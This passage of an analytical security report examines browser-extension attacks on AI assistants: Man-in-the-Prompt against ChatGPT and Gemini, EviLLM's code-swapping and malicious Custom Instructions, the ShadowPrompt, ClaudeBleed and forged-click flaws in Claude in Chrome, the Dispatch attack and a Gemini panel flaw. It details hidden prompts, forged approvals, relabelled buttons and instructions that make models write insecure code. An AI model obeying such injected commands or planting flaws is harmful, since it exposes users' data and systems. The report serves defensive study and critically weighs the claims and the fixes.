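The Gemini demonstration shows more clearly what attackers gain. LayerX used a paid account for Google Workspace, the business version of Gmail, Docs and related services. The Gemini panel in Workspace can search everything the user has permission to read, including meeting summaries.

After the user closes the panel, the extension enters a request in the hidden prompt box, retrieves confidential files through Gemini, and sends the information to the attackers. LayerX found that an extension can also hide the panel by changing the page's code instead of waiting for the user to close it. CyberInsider says both demonstrations used background tabs and deleted chat histories, but LayerX describes these steps only for ChatGPT.

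LayerX lists many other things an extension could request, such as the text of emails, details about a contact, or a list of every document the user can open. An extension could also exploit the panel's autocomplete, which suggests file names as the user types. By trying different combinations of letters, it could collect the names without waiting for the model to answer.

Gemini can also do some of the attackers' analysis. They could ask it for a list of a company's customers or a summary of its sales calls instead of copying hundreds of documents and searching them later.

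None of this breaks Google's access controls, because Gemini looks up only what the user is allowed to see. But Gemini acts as a confused deputy when it opens Google Drive files for an extension that has access only to Gmail.

### Which assistants LayerX tested

LayerX reports testing ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek, but it published full demonstrations only for ChatGPT and Gemini. For the other three, the published result is a tick under "Vulnerable to Man-in-the-Prompt" in a table that CyberInsider reproduces. The tick means that an extension could access the prompt. It doesn't show what data the assistant would reveal or whether the extension could hide its activity. Lombardo writes that the technique "has been proven to work on all major AI tools", which goes further than the evidence for Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek.

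LayerX also argues that the assistants that companies build for their own staff are especially vulnerable, because their developers assume that users are trustworthy and include few safeguards against suspicious questions. The attack would plausibly work on these assistants, since it depends on the web page and not on the model behind it. But LayerX's only example is a hypothetical extension that asks an internal assistant about unreleased product features, and the company doesn't name any internal system that it tested.

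### Does the attack need special permissions?

LayerX describes its ChatGPT extension as having "no permissions at all" and claims that any extension could do the same. Chromium's *Extension Permissions* separates access to special browser functions from access to websites, which takes two forms. A host permission lets an extension use functions such as cookies on a site, while a content script entry only lets it run that script there. A Man-in-the-Prompt extension can work with only a content script entry.

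| Step in the attack | What the manifest must request | Warning when the user installs the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Open ChatGPT in a background tab | Nothing | None |
| Fill in ChatGPT's prompt box and read the answer | A content script on chatgpt.com | "Read and change your data on chatgpt.com" |
| Fill in the Gemini panel in Gmail and read the answer | A content script on mail.google.com | "Read and change your data on mail.google.com" |
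| Send the answer to the attackers | Nothing, if their server accepts requests from other origins | None |

LayerX's claim is therefore true of special browser functions but false of access to the website. Google's *Permissions requested by apps and extensions*, a help page for users, rates access to a list of websites as a medium alert, above access to bookmarks or browsing history. LayerX includes the missing condition in its own technical explanation, which refers to extensions "with scripting access to the DOM". Hackread's phrase "minimal declared permissions" is more accurate than "no permissions". *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025), a paper on password theft by extensions, also treats website access as something the user must approve.

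LayerX's researchers may not have seen a warning during their tests. According to Google, Chrome shows none when someone loads an "unpacked" extension, which comes from a folder on the computer instead of the store. Developers often test extensions this way, though LayerX doesn't say how it installed its own. Criminals could avoid the warning by persuading a victim to load an extension from a folder. The Chromium project doesn't consider that a security bug, because the user is choosing to run untrusted code with tools meant for developers.

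When a user clicks on an extension, it can get temporary access to the current tab without having shown an install warning. That wouldn't be enough for the ChatGPT demonstration, because the user never clicks on the extension in the background tab. It could be enough for the Gemini attack if the user clicked on the extension while reading Gmail, but the access would end when they closed the tab or went to another site.

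The claim that "any" extension can carry out the attack is also too broad. An extension that runs only on a recipe website can't reach ChatGPT, and an update can't add ChatGPT to its list of sites without the user's approval. But attackers who take over an extension that already has access to every website can add the attack in an update, with no new warning. CPO Magazine's *Man in the Prompt* cites a February 2025 case in which attackers compromised 16 popular Chrome extensions and put about 3.2 million users at risk.

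LayerX is right that the permissions reveal little about the danger, because a legitimate prompt manager produces the same ChatGPT warning as a malicious extension. LayerX also says that security tools that score extensions by their permissions would rate its extension as low risk. This would be true of tools that check only for special browser functions. A tool that also checks where content scripts run would detect the access to ChatGPT, but not what the extension does there.

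### How many people are at risk

According to LayerX, 99 percent of enterprise users have at least one browser extension and 53 percent have more than ten. The company concludes that "practically any user is vulnerable", but its figures count all extensions, including harmless ones and ones that can't run on an AI website, so they don't measure how many people have one that could carry out this attack.

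SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data* gives the 99 percent as a share of enterprises, not users. That would be a much weaker finding, because a company with thousands of employees would count even if only one of them had an extension.

LayerX also lists monthly visits to each assistant's website, including 5 billion for ChatGPT. One person can visit many times a month, so this isn't a count of people either.

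LayerX has a financial interest in the threat. Its page for *ChatGPT, GenAI Tools Open to ‘Man in the Prompt’ Browser Attack* (Eshed, 2025) advertises the company's protection against risky extensions and against leaks of sensitive data to AI tools. This is a reason for caution about its estimates of scale, but less of a reason to doubt the mechanism, which fits Chromium's documentation and which LLM-for-X had already used for a harmless purpose.

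CPO Magazine calls the attack "theoretical" but reports that both demonstrations worked. The demonstrations show that the attack is feasible once a malicious extension is in the browser, but they are not evidence that criminals have used it.

### Google's response and later findings

LayerX reported its findings to Google, which decided they were not a software vulnerability. LayerX told SecurityWeek it agreed that the problem did not need a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It described a more general weakness, which is that an extension needs very little privilege to interact with a language model. SecurityWeek expected other AI developers to agree with Google but did not report any responses from them.

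Google's decision is consistent with Chromium's rule that an extension may change any page it has permission to change. Blocking all extensions from chat boxes would also disable the prompt managers that people install on purpose.

Other extensions can still influence an assistant that is built into the browser or runs as a separate extension, even though its prompt box is no longer in the web page. LayerX later found that other extensions could send commands to Claude in Chrome. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that malicious extensions could also manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

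## EviLLM: an extension that swaps in vulnerable code

EviLLM, an attack that researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology described in October 2026, puts security flaws into software that people write with an AI assistant's help. A Man-in-the-Prompt extension instead takes data by prompting the victim's assistant. The paper *Beware EviLLM* presents two versions of EviLLM. One changes the settings of the victim's ChatGPT account. The other is a browser extension that leaves ChatGPT's code unchanged on screen but puts an insecure version on the clipboard when the user copies it.

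### The attackers' aim

The attack succeeds only if the code contains a flaw that the attackers can exploit and the developer accepts the code and deploys it. A typical flaw is SQL injection, which lets a visitor to a website run commands on its database by typing them into a form. Attackers could later use it to steal the records of every account holder, including people who have never installed a malicious extension.

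The researchers assume that the developer is "vibe coding", or relying on AI-written code with little review. The attackers need either the victim's ChatGPT login or an extension in the victim's browser. They have no access to OpenAI's servers or to the training of its models.

### Changing the victim's Custom Instructions

Custom Instructions, introduced in July 2023, is a ChatGPT setting where users write preferences they want applied to every conversation. ChatGPT receives this text with each prompt. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, changes take effect immediately in all chats, including existing ones. The text can be up to 1,500 characters on the free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others.

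An attacker who logs in to the account can use this setting to tell ChatGPT to write insecure code. When tested in June 2025, ChatGPT sent no notification of a change, even one made from another continent. The instructions don't appear in the chat window either, so the victim would have to open the settings to find them.

Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, a blog post published soon after the feature's release, had already shown how an intruder could use custom instructions to keep leaking data from a victim's chats. It compared the technique to the forwarding rules that intruders set up in email accounts. In October 2025, LayerX reported a way to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, a similar feature that stores information between conversations.

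Coding assistants also store instructions that attackers can alter. In March 2025 the security company Pillar Security hid instructions in rules files, which tell an assistant how to write code for a project. SC Media reports that the assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor both added an outside script to a web page without telling the user. Cisco later altered the memory of Anthropic's Claude Code so that it gave insecure advice, and Anthropic changed the product in response.

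One version of EviLLM puts hidden instructions in the Custom Instructions setting of the victim's own ChatGPT account. It relies on a stolen login to change this setting, but an extension that runs on ChatGPT's website could plausibly make the same change, because users edit the setting in a web page.

### Swapping the code at the copy button

The extension version works in six steps:

1. The user sends a prompt. The extension lets it go to ChatGPT unchanged and sends a copy to the attackers' server.
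2. The server looks for keywords in the prompt to choose a suitable flaw. Words about websites or databases lead to SQL injection, and words containing "crypt" lead to weak encryption.
3. The server adds instructions to write that flaw and gives the prompt to the attackers' own model. The researchers used Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that anyone can download.
4. ChatGPT's answer appears on screen unchanged.
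5. The extension also receives the other model's answer and pairs the blocks of code in the two answers.
6. When the user presses ChatGPT's "copy code" button, the extension puts the attackers' version on the clipboard. The user then pastes it into their editor.

The hidden instructions reach only the attackers' model. ChatGPT receives exactly what the user wrote, so EviLLM is not, strictly speaking, a hidden-instruction extension. It is closer to SquareX's fake sidebar, which, according to SecurityWeek, also generates its answers with a separate language model. But unlike the sidebar, which displays the harmful answer, EviLLM displays a genuine one, so even a careful check of the code on ChatGPT's page would not reveal the vulnerable code.

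The extension needs access to the clipboard, a content script on ChatGPT's website and a connection to the attackers' server. The researchers point out that popular extensions often request more access. But the content script alone triggers the same install warning as a Man-in-the-Prompt extension for ChatGPT.

The two models write their answers independently, so the extension has to work out which blocks of code correspond. It uses each block's programming language label, and pairs two blocks only if each is the only one in that language in its answer. For example, if both answers contain a single block of Python, the extension swaps them. If either contains two, it doesn't swap any Python, and the copy button copies ChatGPT's real code.

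The researchers call this rule "fail-safe" because, when the extension can't find a clear match, the user gets working code and has no reason to be suspicious. If the extension guessed, it could paste a block that does a different job. But the swap fails whenever an answer splits the code into several blocks in one language. The rule also compares only the languages, so a swapped block can still differ noticeably from the one on screen.

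### Getting the models to write flawed code

The researchers tested GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and Llama 3.2 3B on 13 types of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses. They preferred flaws that attackers can almost always exploit. Most of the prompts came from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations and a 2022 study of Copilot's security.

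The researchers gave each prompt to the models three times with the malicious instructions and three times without them. They then checked the code with CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding security flaws, and reviewed irregular cases by hand. An attack on ChatGPT counted as successful only if the explanation around the code didn't reveal the problem. The explanation didn't matter for Llama, because the extension uses only Llama's code.

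The researchers sorted the responses into four kinds:

| Kind of response | What the model did | What the attackers had to do | Examples with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead on arrival | Wrote flawed code for an ordinary request | Nothing | Unchecked input, unsafe file uploads |
| Gullible | Followed a direct instruction | Describe the flaw they wanted | Weak encryption, secrets written to log files |
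| Vigilant | Ignored a direct instruction | Supply a safety check with a small error in it | Cross-site scripting, which lets attackers run code in other visitors' browsers |
| Comply with warnings | Wrote the flaw but warned the user | Suppress the warning or disguise the flaw's name | Passwords written into the code |

Some flaws fell into two categories. To get GPT-4o to write code vulnerable to SQL injection, for instance, the researchers had to both supply a faulty check and deal with warnings.

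The claim that EviLLM can inject 13 types of flaw is somewhat overstated, because GPT-4o produced three of them and Llama produced four without any malicious instructions. The paper also gives only a category for each flaw, not the share of attempts that succeeded, so it doesn't show how reliable the attack is.

### Would it work on newer models?

The reported model tests date from January 2025, and both models are now old. Their age matters less for the extension, because the attackers choose the second model. They could keep using an old one or train their own to write flawed code, and better safeguards in ChatGPT would make no difference.

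Small models also remain easy to misuse. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) tested ten downloadable models of roughly Llama's size or somewhat larger. When a comment in the code contained an instruction to write something insecure, 77 to 92 percent of the results had a serious flaw, compared with 2 to 5 percent on ordinary tasks. The two sets of tasks also differed in other ways, so the comments may not explain the whole gap.

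The Custom Instructions version depends on how the victim's assistant behaves, and the newer evidence is mixed. In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) stored insecure preferences in the memories of four assistants. They were studying developers' own careless habits, but an attacker could store the same text. Vulnerability rates rose by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points, depending on the assistant and the programming language. The rates for the newest models, Qwen-3.5-Plus and Grok-4.2, tested in spring 2026, rose only slightly in Python, but Grok's rate in JavaScript rose from 51 to 91 percent.

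Chen and colleagues also found that stored preferences produced fewer warnings than typed ones. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, warned the user about 28 percent of its vulnerable programs when the preference came from memory and 67 percent when the same preference was in the user's prompt.

In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) found that planted memory files had no clear effect on newer coding agents. They planted files that presented the removal of safety checks as good engineering, then gave 36 tasks to Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and to another agent, OpenCode, with two Chinese models. The share of secure results changed by -8 to +6 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages, so a developer would often have learned that the file had influenced the code.

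This doesn't prove that current models resist the attack. The researchers ran each task only once per condition, too few times to detect a modest effect, and all the tasks were in C and C++. Their files also lacked the direction to keep quiet that some of EviLLM's instructions include. The Custom Instructions attack would probably still work on some current models and for some flaws, but nobody has published a test of it on a current version of ChatGPT.

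### The user study

Between November 2024 and May 2025, the Georgia Tech researchers had 21 volunteers use ChatGPT to write two Python programs. One program saved website comments in a database and retrieved the latest five. The other encrypted and decrypted messages. Eight participants used a ChatGPT account with malicious Custom Instructions, and 13 used a browser with the malicious extension. They submitted their programs through a web page, and the researchers checked each one for the planted flaw.

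Seven of the eight participants in the Custom Instructions group and 10 of the 13 in the extension group submitted code with both flaws. The other four submitted code with neither.

The paper's abstract describes these results as the number of people who "did not notice" the flaws, but the researchers counted flaws in the submitted code. One of the ten in the extension group noticed a browser warning that ChatGPT's site was not secure and submitted the flawed code anyway. The four with clean code hadn't recognized the attack. The researchers attribute two of these cases to shortcomings in the attack. A third participant typed the code by hand instead of using the copy button. The fourth noticed that the wrong text was being pasted, but thought a previous participant had left it on the clipboard.

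In a survey after the tasks, 17 of the 21 said they had definitely or probably considered that ChatGPT might make mistakes. But nine said they "rarely" considered that its output might be malicious, and four said they "never" did. According to the paper, these 13 answered this way "even after witnessing such an attack", but almost none of them knew they had witnessed one.

People who had considered the possibility of malicious output tended to submit fewer flaws, but this moderate correlation (r = -0.44, p = 0.04) is weak evidence that awareness protects people. Everyone submitted either both flaws or neither, so the result depends on the four participants with clean code, and none of them avoided the flaws by recognising the attack. The researchers tested nine factors, including confidence and programming expertise, and nine independent tests have about a one in three chance of producing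 at least one significant result by luck. A second method of calculating the correlation gave p = 0.06, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

### How far the results can be trusted

With only 8 participants for one version and 13 for the other, the true success rate of either could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 percent to over 90 percent.

The participants were unpaid student volunteers interested in the research, and the researchers describe most of them as graduate students with security training. They might be better than average at spotting flaws, but they might also take less care over a practice task than professionals would over their own product. Everyone in the Custom Instructions group was a master's student, while seven of the 13 in the extension group were undergraduates, so the study can't show which version is more effective.

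The tasks suited the extension. Each required a Python program, and the first specified a single complete script, so ChatGPT was likely to return one block of code for the extension to swap. The matching rule would have more chances to fail on a larger project.

The researchers also left out 22 people who had tried an earlier version of the extension. Only two submitted both flaws, and 17 submitted neither. They blame most of these failures on the extension's design, which they then improved, so reporting the later version separately is reasonable. But they did count the pilot participants in the Custom Instructions group, where the attack had worked from the start.

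The excluded results also show that people can catch the attack, since four of the 22 noticed something wrong. One compared the code from the copy button with code selected by hand from the same answer and found they didn't match. Another realised the copy button was delivering different, insecure code. The improved extension still swaps the code, so the same comparison would expose it.

Finally, the study had no control group using an unaltered ChatGPT, so it is hard to know how many of the flaws would have appeared anyway. Code is often insecure whether AI or a person writes it. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers worked with and without Copilot, and none produced a fully secure program in either condition.

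The excluded participants are a rough substitute for a control group. They used ChatGPT with an extension that often failed to swap the code, and most of their programs had neither flaw. This suggests that ChatGPT's own code was usually free of both flaws and that the attack caused most of the flaws in the main study.

### Countermeasures and their costs

The researchers discuss four defences. The first is for users to read the code more carefully. They doubt this would be enough, because attackers need only one type of flaw that the user doesn't recognise. Some flaws are also nearly invisible. For example, replacing a semicolon in a safety check with a similar-looking character from another alphabet can disable part of the check. Developers normally avoid such problems by using trusted libraries, which takes less expertise than finding flaws in someone else's code.

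As a second defence, AI companies could make their models refuse requests for vulnerable code. This can't stop the extension, because it uses the attackers' model, and the researchers expect attackers to get around it in Custom Instructions. Companies could instead filter the finished answer, but users would have to wait for all of it before seeing any. The filter would also check only ChatGPT's real code, not the version on the clipboard.

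Better protection for Custom Instructions would address the version of the attack that relies on a stolen login. The researchers suggest requiring a physical device to approve changes, emailing an alert, or showing the current instructions in the chat window. They reported their findings to OpenAI through its security reporting programme.

OpenAI has since added an optional setting that makes accounts harder to break into. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026) says the setting, announced in April 2026, replaces passwords with passkeys or hardware keys and alerts users to new logins. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* says its support staff can't restore access for people who use the setting and lose their keys. The setting protects the login, not the instructions themselves, so it wouldn't stop an extension in a browser where the user is already logged in.

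Assistants could also screen stored instructions for insecure requests. Chen and colleagues had language models check preferences before an assistant saved them to memory, and the models caught all 57 insecure entries in under three seconds each on average. But they didn't measure how often the filter would block harmless preferences. Their test entries also named insecure methods openly, while some of EviLLM's instructions hide the flaw in a faulty safety check.

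The fourth defence is to scan code for flaws before using it. Of the four, only this one works against both versions without relying on the user to spot the flaw, because it checks the code that reaches the developer's computer. However, scanners miss some flaws and flag some safe code. In the tests by Munir and colleagues, the best single tool missed about a third of the vulnerable programs. Fixing what a scanner finds also takes programming knowledge that a vibe coder may not have, and asking the compromised ChatGPT for a corrected version could bring the flaw back.

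## Claude in Chrome: commands from other extensions

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, is itself an extension. Between December 2025 and May 2026, three security companies told Anthropic about ways for outsiders to give Claude commands. ClaudeBleed, found by LayerX, and a later flaw found by Manifold Security let another extension command Claude. An earlier flaw, ShadowPrompt, let a website do the same. In all three cases, the Claude extension treated a message or a click on Anthropic's own website as a request from the user.

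### How the website sends commands to the extension

Claude in Chrome needs the "debugger" permission, which lets it control the browser and take screenshots, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. The user types requests in a side panel that other extensions can't access.

The Claude extension's manifest also lets Anthropic's website, claude.ai, send it messages. Anthropic designed one type of message for the demonstration that new users see. The extension passed the prompt in this message to Claude as though the user had typed it. Anyone who could send the message could make requests of an agent already logged in to the user's accounts. Both ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed relied on this type of message.

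### ShadowPrompt: commands from a website

Koi reported ShadowPrompt to Anthropic on December 26, 2025, and published it in March 2026. At the time of the report, the extension accepted messages from every subdomain of claude.ai. One subdomain hosted CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, with code from another company, Arkose Labs.

Koi found that an old version of the CAPTCHA code, still online, had a cross-site scripting flaw. It accepted text from any website without checking the sender, and displayed the text in a way that let code inside it run. An attacker's page could load the old CAPTCHA in an invisible frame and send it a script. The script would run on Anthropic's subdomain, so the Claude extension would accept its messages.

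The victim only had to visit the attacker's page. In Koi's demonstration, the page obtained a lasting access token for the victim's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts. Koi says the flaw put "millions at risk", but its figure of over 3 million users is everyone who had the extension, and Koi reports no real attacks.

Anthropic confirmed the flaw within a day. On January 15, 2026, it restricted the extension to accepting messages only from claude.ai itself, not from its subdomains. Arkose Labs fixed the CAPTCHA in February, which also protected people who still had an older version of the extension.

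This stopped the attack because an outside website can't normally run a script on claude.ai. But a browser extension can, if the user has given it access to the site.

### ClaudeBleed: commands from a second extension

LayerX reported ClaudeBleed to Anthropic on April 27, 2026, and made it public in May. LayerX's proof-of-concept extension had a content script for claude.ai that ran outside the isolated world, as Urban VPN's scripts did. Chrome treated the script as part of the page, so its messages came from the claude.ai address. The Claude extension checked the address but could not check which script on the site had sent the message.

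LayerX says that any extension could do this, "even one with no special permissions at all". As with Man-in-the-Prompt, that leaves out access to the website, which produces an install warning naming claude.ai. The warning would not mention Gmail, Google Drive or GitHub, a service where programmers store code, yet the extension could reach all three through Claude. In its demonstrations, LayerX got Claude to:

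- take a file from a Google Drive folder and share it with an outsider;
- send an email in the user's name;
- copy source code from a private GitHub repository;
- summarise the last five emails, send the summary to an outside address and delete the sent message.

Claude asked for approval before sensitive actions such as sending email. LayerX's extension repeatedly sent approval messages until Claude went ahead, even when Claude had asked for a more specific answer. LayerX concluded that the approvals were not firmly tied to particular actions.

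Unlike a Man-in-the-Prompt extension, LayerX's extension couldn't copy Claude's answers, because they appeared in the side panel. LayerX had to repeat its commands and look for results elsewhere, such as an email arriving. This makes the attack less reliable, but it also means the stolen data can leave through the victim's own Gmail or Drive account. A company that watches for connections to attackers' servers might not notice the theft.

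Some actions remained off limits, such as sharing an organisation's Google Drive files with outsiders. LayerX got around this by changing the page Claude was looking at. It removed words such as "private" and "password", gave the share button a harmless label, and told Claude to press it. Rilide uses the same trick on people when it rewrites a withdrawal email.

Editing the Google Drive page required more than ClaudeBleed, because a content script that runs only on claude.ai can't change a page on Drive. LayerX's extension must either have had access to Drive as well or have made Claude change the page, and LayerX doesn't say which. With access to Drive, the extension could probably have pressed the share button without Claude.

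The mistake was in Anthropic's extension, which connected a website to a much more powerful agent and checked only the address. Chrome let another extension with access to that site act on it, as Chrome's documentation describes. CyberScoop quotes LayerX's claim that the flaw "effectively breaks Chrome's extension security", which wrongly blames Chrome.

### Anthropic's fix and LayerX's objections

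Anthropic told LayerX on April 28 that it already knew about the problem from an earlier report. It said the next version would remove the code that received the messages. Version 1.0.70, released on May 6, kept that code but required the user's approval in the side panel before Claude opened a website, interacted with a page or summarised one. Another extension can't click inside the panel, so repeatedly sending approval messages no longer worked.

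LayerX still found two ways around the new approval step. Claude in Chrome had a default mode, "Ask before acting", and a second mode, "Act without asking". The second mode had no approval step, so the original attack worked as before. LayerX's extension could also detect when a user had turned this mode on.

LayerX also found that it could open a separate side panel that skipped approvals. This is the more serious objection because it affected even users who had chosen the safer setting, "Ask before acting". In a video, LayerX's extension made the patched version open a Drive file named "Top Secret" and share it with an outsider.

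Later in May, Anthropic also limited what the website could ask for. According to The Hacker News (2026), outside callers could choose only from nine fixed tasks, with prompts written by Anthropic and stored in the extension. Attackers could no longer write their own prompts, which ruled out most of what LayerX had demonstrated. But Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) notes that the change did not restrict who could make the requests.

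### A forged click starts a task

Manifold Security examined the extension after Anthropic introduced the list of nine tasks. Three are practice prompts for new users. Three others operate the food delivery service DoorDash, the customer records service Salesforce and the property listings site Zillow. The last three read the user's Gmail, calendar and latest Google Doc with its comments.

A task normally starts when a new user clicks a button on claude.ai. The Claude extension runs a content script on that page that waits for the click. The script reads the task's name from the button, checks that it is one of the nine, and causes the side panel to open with the matching prompt.

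Browsers mark each click as coming from a person or from a script, but Claude's content script did not check the mark. Manifold researcher Ax Sharma found the omission, according to TechRadar. A second extension with access to claude.ai could create its own copy of the button, name one of the tasks and simulate a click.

Manifold demonstrated this by pasting six lines of code into the developer console on claude.ai. It didn't build a second extension, but one should be able to do the same thing, since a content script can create the same button and simulate the same click. The result didn't depend on which Claude model was running, because the missing check was in the extension's ordinary code.

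By itself, the forged click opened the panel and loaded a task. In "Ask before acting" mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, and might have wondered why the panel had opened. In "Act without asking" mode, the task ran immediately. On a standard severity scale, Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the first mode and 9.6 in the second.

The higher score may overstate what attackers would gain. The Gmail task makes Claude read the user's mail, but the result appears in the side panel, where another extension can't see it. The Hacker News does not describe a step that sends the result to the attackers. They could try emailing the victim hidden instructions and then using the forged click to make Claude read the email, but that would be a second attack, and Anthropic's defences against planted instructions would apply.

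Malwarebytes warns that a rogue extension could make Claude send emails and copy private GitHub repositories. ClaudeBleed allowed both before Anthropic introduced the nine tasks, but an extension can't use the forged click to request either action.

### A setting that skips permissions

Manifold's second finding was that the extension's side panel started in a mode that skipped every permission check if the address used to open it contained a certain setting. The user didn't have to agree to this. A red banner warned that Claude could act without asking, but it appeared only after the session had begun.

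Only the Claude extension could create an address with this setting, so other extensions could not exploit it. Manifold was concerned that a future bug might let an outsider add the setting. A forged click could then start a task without approval, whatever mode the user had chosen.

In version 1.0.70, LayerX could open a panel from outside the extension and have it run without approvals. Manifold first reported its findings against version 1.0.72, so Anthropic may have closed LayerX's route between the two versions.

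### Anthropic's response and the situation since July

Manifold reported both findings on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed both reports. It said the forged click was part of the problem it was already tracking under ClaudeBleed, which "remains open pending a complete fix". On the second finding, it argued that the extension used the setting only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended.

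Anthropic marked its internal report on the underlying problem as resolved before June 9. But when Manifold checked version 1.0.80 on July 7, the relevant code had not changed. The Hacker News unpacked the same version and confirmed that both weaknesses were still there. As of July 14, Anthropic had released no patch and published no response.

In August, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced that the extension could now act without approval for each step. A classifier, which is a separate program, checks whether each action is safe and matches what the user asked for.

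The approval modes have also changed. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* calls the old modes "Manually approve" and "Skip all approvals". It adds a third, "Automatically approve", which uses the classifier and is the default in the newer version of the side panel. In July, the approval box was the main protection against a forged click for users who kept the default settings. Under the new default, Claude asks for approval only when the classifier flags an action.

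The classifier might stop Claude from sending private files to a stranger, but it is less likely to stop a forged request to read the user's mail. Some actions need explicit permission in every mode. These include deleting emails, which LayerX's extension did to hide its activity, but not reading mail or sending a message.

Anthropic's published tests don't settle the question either, because their attacks used instructions hidden in web content. None of those attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 with all safeguards on. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* also describes such instructions as the biggest risk and doesn't mention other extensions.

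The July check appears to be the latest published test of the forged click, so it is unclear whether the technique still works. Ofonagoro reports that extensions also manipulated Claude in Chrome and other agents in the BragJack tests, published in September.

### Why a trusted website does not prove consent

The flaws differ in what they allowed alone and what else the attackers needed:

| Flaw | What the attackers needed first | What the flaw allowed by itself | What required something more |
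|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowPrompt | A visit to their web page | Any prompt, with no approval from the user | Nothing further in Koi's demonstration |
| ClaudeBleed, before May 6 | An extension with access to claude.ai | Any prompt, with forged approvals | Relabelling a button in Google Drive required a way to edit that page |
| ClaudeBleed, version 1.0.70 | The same | Any prompt, with an approval step in the panel | Avoiding approval required "Act without asking" or a second panel |
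| Forged click | The same | Opening the panel with one of nine tasks | Running the task required the user's approval or "Act without asking" |
| Skipped permissions | Another bug that let them add the setting | Nothing from outside the extension | Any use by attackers |

A message's origin identifies the website it came from. It doesn't show the Claude extension which script sent the message, because claude.ai can contain code from Anthropic and from every extension that the user allows to run there. It also doesn't show whether the user authorised the message, meaning that they wanted that particular action.

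Each repair dealt with only part of the problem. The January fix excluded scripts on other subdomains, but not another extension's script on claude.ai. LayerX recommended that the Claude extension verify the sender of each message. That would have blocked ClaudeBleed but not the forged click, because Claude's own content script accepts the click and then sends the message to open the panel.

Manifold suggested rejecting simulated clicks, which would take one line of code. But a real click doesn't always show what the user wants, because an extension that controls the page could mislabel the button and wait for the user to press it. An approval box in the side panel is better evidence, because another extension can't press its button or change its description of what the user is approving.

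Dispatch, another Anthropic feature, lets people send tasks from their phone to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on their computer. In *ThisBash Escape*, a November 2026 report for the security company Forever Security, Gal Weizman found that Dispatch also accepted tasks from any signed-in session on claude.ai. In the report's test, a script on the site asked Claude to install a software package. Claude hesitated because the package was unfamiliar, so the script sent a reassuring reply in the user's name. The script also pressed every "Allow" button that appeared, which it could do because the approval box was on the website.

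The package only opened the Calculator app, but malicious software could have used the same route. Weizman argues that a signed-in session "is not, by itself, evidence that the user authorized a command".

The attack required an extension with access to claude.ai and a user signed in to both the website and Claude Desktop with Dispatch turned on. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) notes that the test used a single computer. The researchers say an extension on a home computer could also control a work laptop signed in to the same Claude account, but they did not demonstrate this. They report no real attacks.

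Forever Security reported the flaw on May 14. Anthropic accepted the report as valid but closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had found internally. In October, Anthropic told the researchers it planned to retire Dispatch by the end of the month. According to the feature's help page in early November, Dispatch was closed to new users, but some existing users could keep it "for now". Weizman says Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions also allow the same attack, but the report includes no test of either.

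## Gemini in Chrome and the BragJack tests: taking over built-in assistants

Google builds Gemini in Chrome into the browser, where extensions are not supposed to reach it. In 2025 Gal Weizman, then a researcher at Unit 42, found that an extension could run its own code inside the assistant's panel to read files and switch on the camera. Weizman later worked at Forever Security, the company that published ThisBash Escape, and applied the same idea to Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera's AI browser Neon and Claude in Chrome. Forever Security published the combined results in September 2026 as BragJack.

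### Why the Gemini panel had more power than a tab

The panel opens when the user clicks a Gemini button in Chrome's title bar. According to SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability Allowed Hijacking Chrome’s Gemini Live AI Assistant*, Google designed it to summarise content, automate certain tasks and help the user understand the page on screen.

The panel contains a web application from gemini.google.com that anyone can also open in an ordinary tab, where it has only the powers of a website. In the panel, Chrome connects it to functions for reading local files, taking screenshots, and using the camera and microphone. Unit 42 explains that an assistant needs this privileged access to see what the user sees and complete multi-step tasks.

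Browsers give extensions more privileges than web pages but fewer than the browser itself. An extension is allowed to rewrite a page, but not to control another extension or the browser's own components. The application in the Gemini panel was both a web page, which extensions are allowed to change, and part of the browser, which they are not.

### How an extension got inside

The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-0628, involved declarativeNetRequest, a browser function. Extensions use it to intercept web traffic and change properties of the requests a page sends and the responses it receives. Ad blockers, for example, use it to stop requests that would help advertisers track people.

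Chrome deliberately lets extensions alter the Gemini website's traffic and insert their own JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, when the site is open in a tab. Unit 42 found that Chrome also allowed this when the Gemini panel loaded the same address. Chrome treated the inserted code as part of Gemini and gave it the panel's powers.

Unit 42 considers the same interference in an ordinary tab "trivial" because it gives the extension no special powers. It can still expose a user's conversations with Gemini, as the chat-harvesting extensions did with other assistants. But the user has given the extension access to that website, whereas users don't agree to let an extension control part of the browser when they install it.

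### What the extension gained

In its report to Google, Unit 42 demonstrated that an ordinary extension could use the panel to:

- start the camera and microphone without asking the user;
- reach files and folders on the computer;
- take screenshots of tabs showing any website with an encrypted (https) connection;
- display a phishing page inside the panel.

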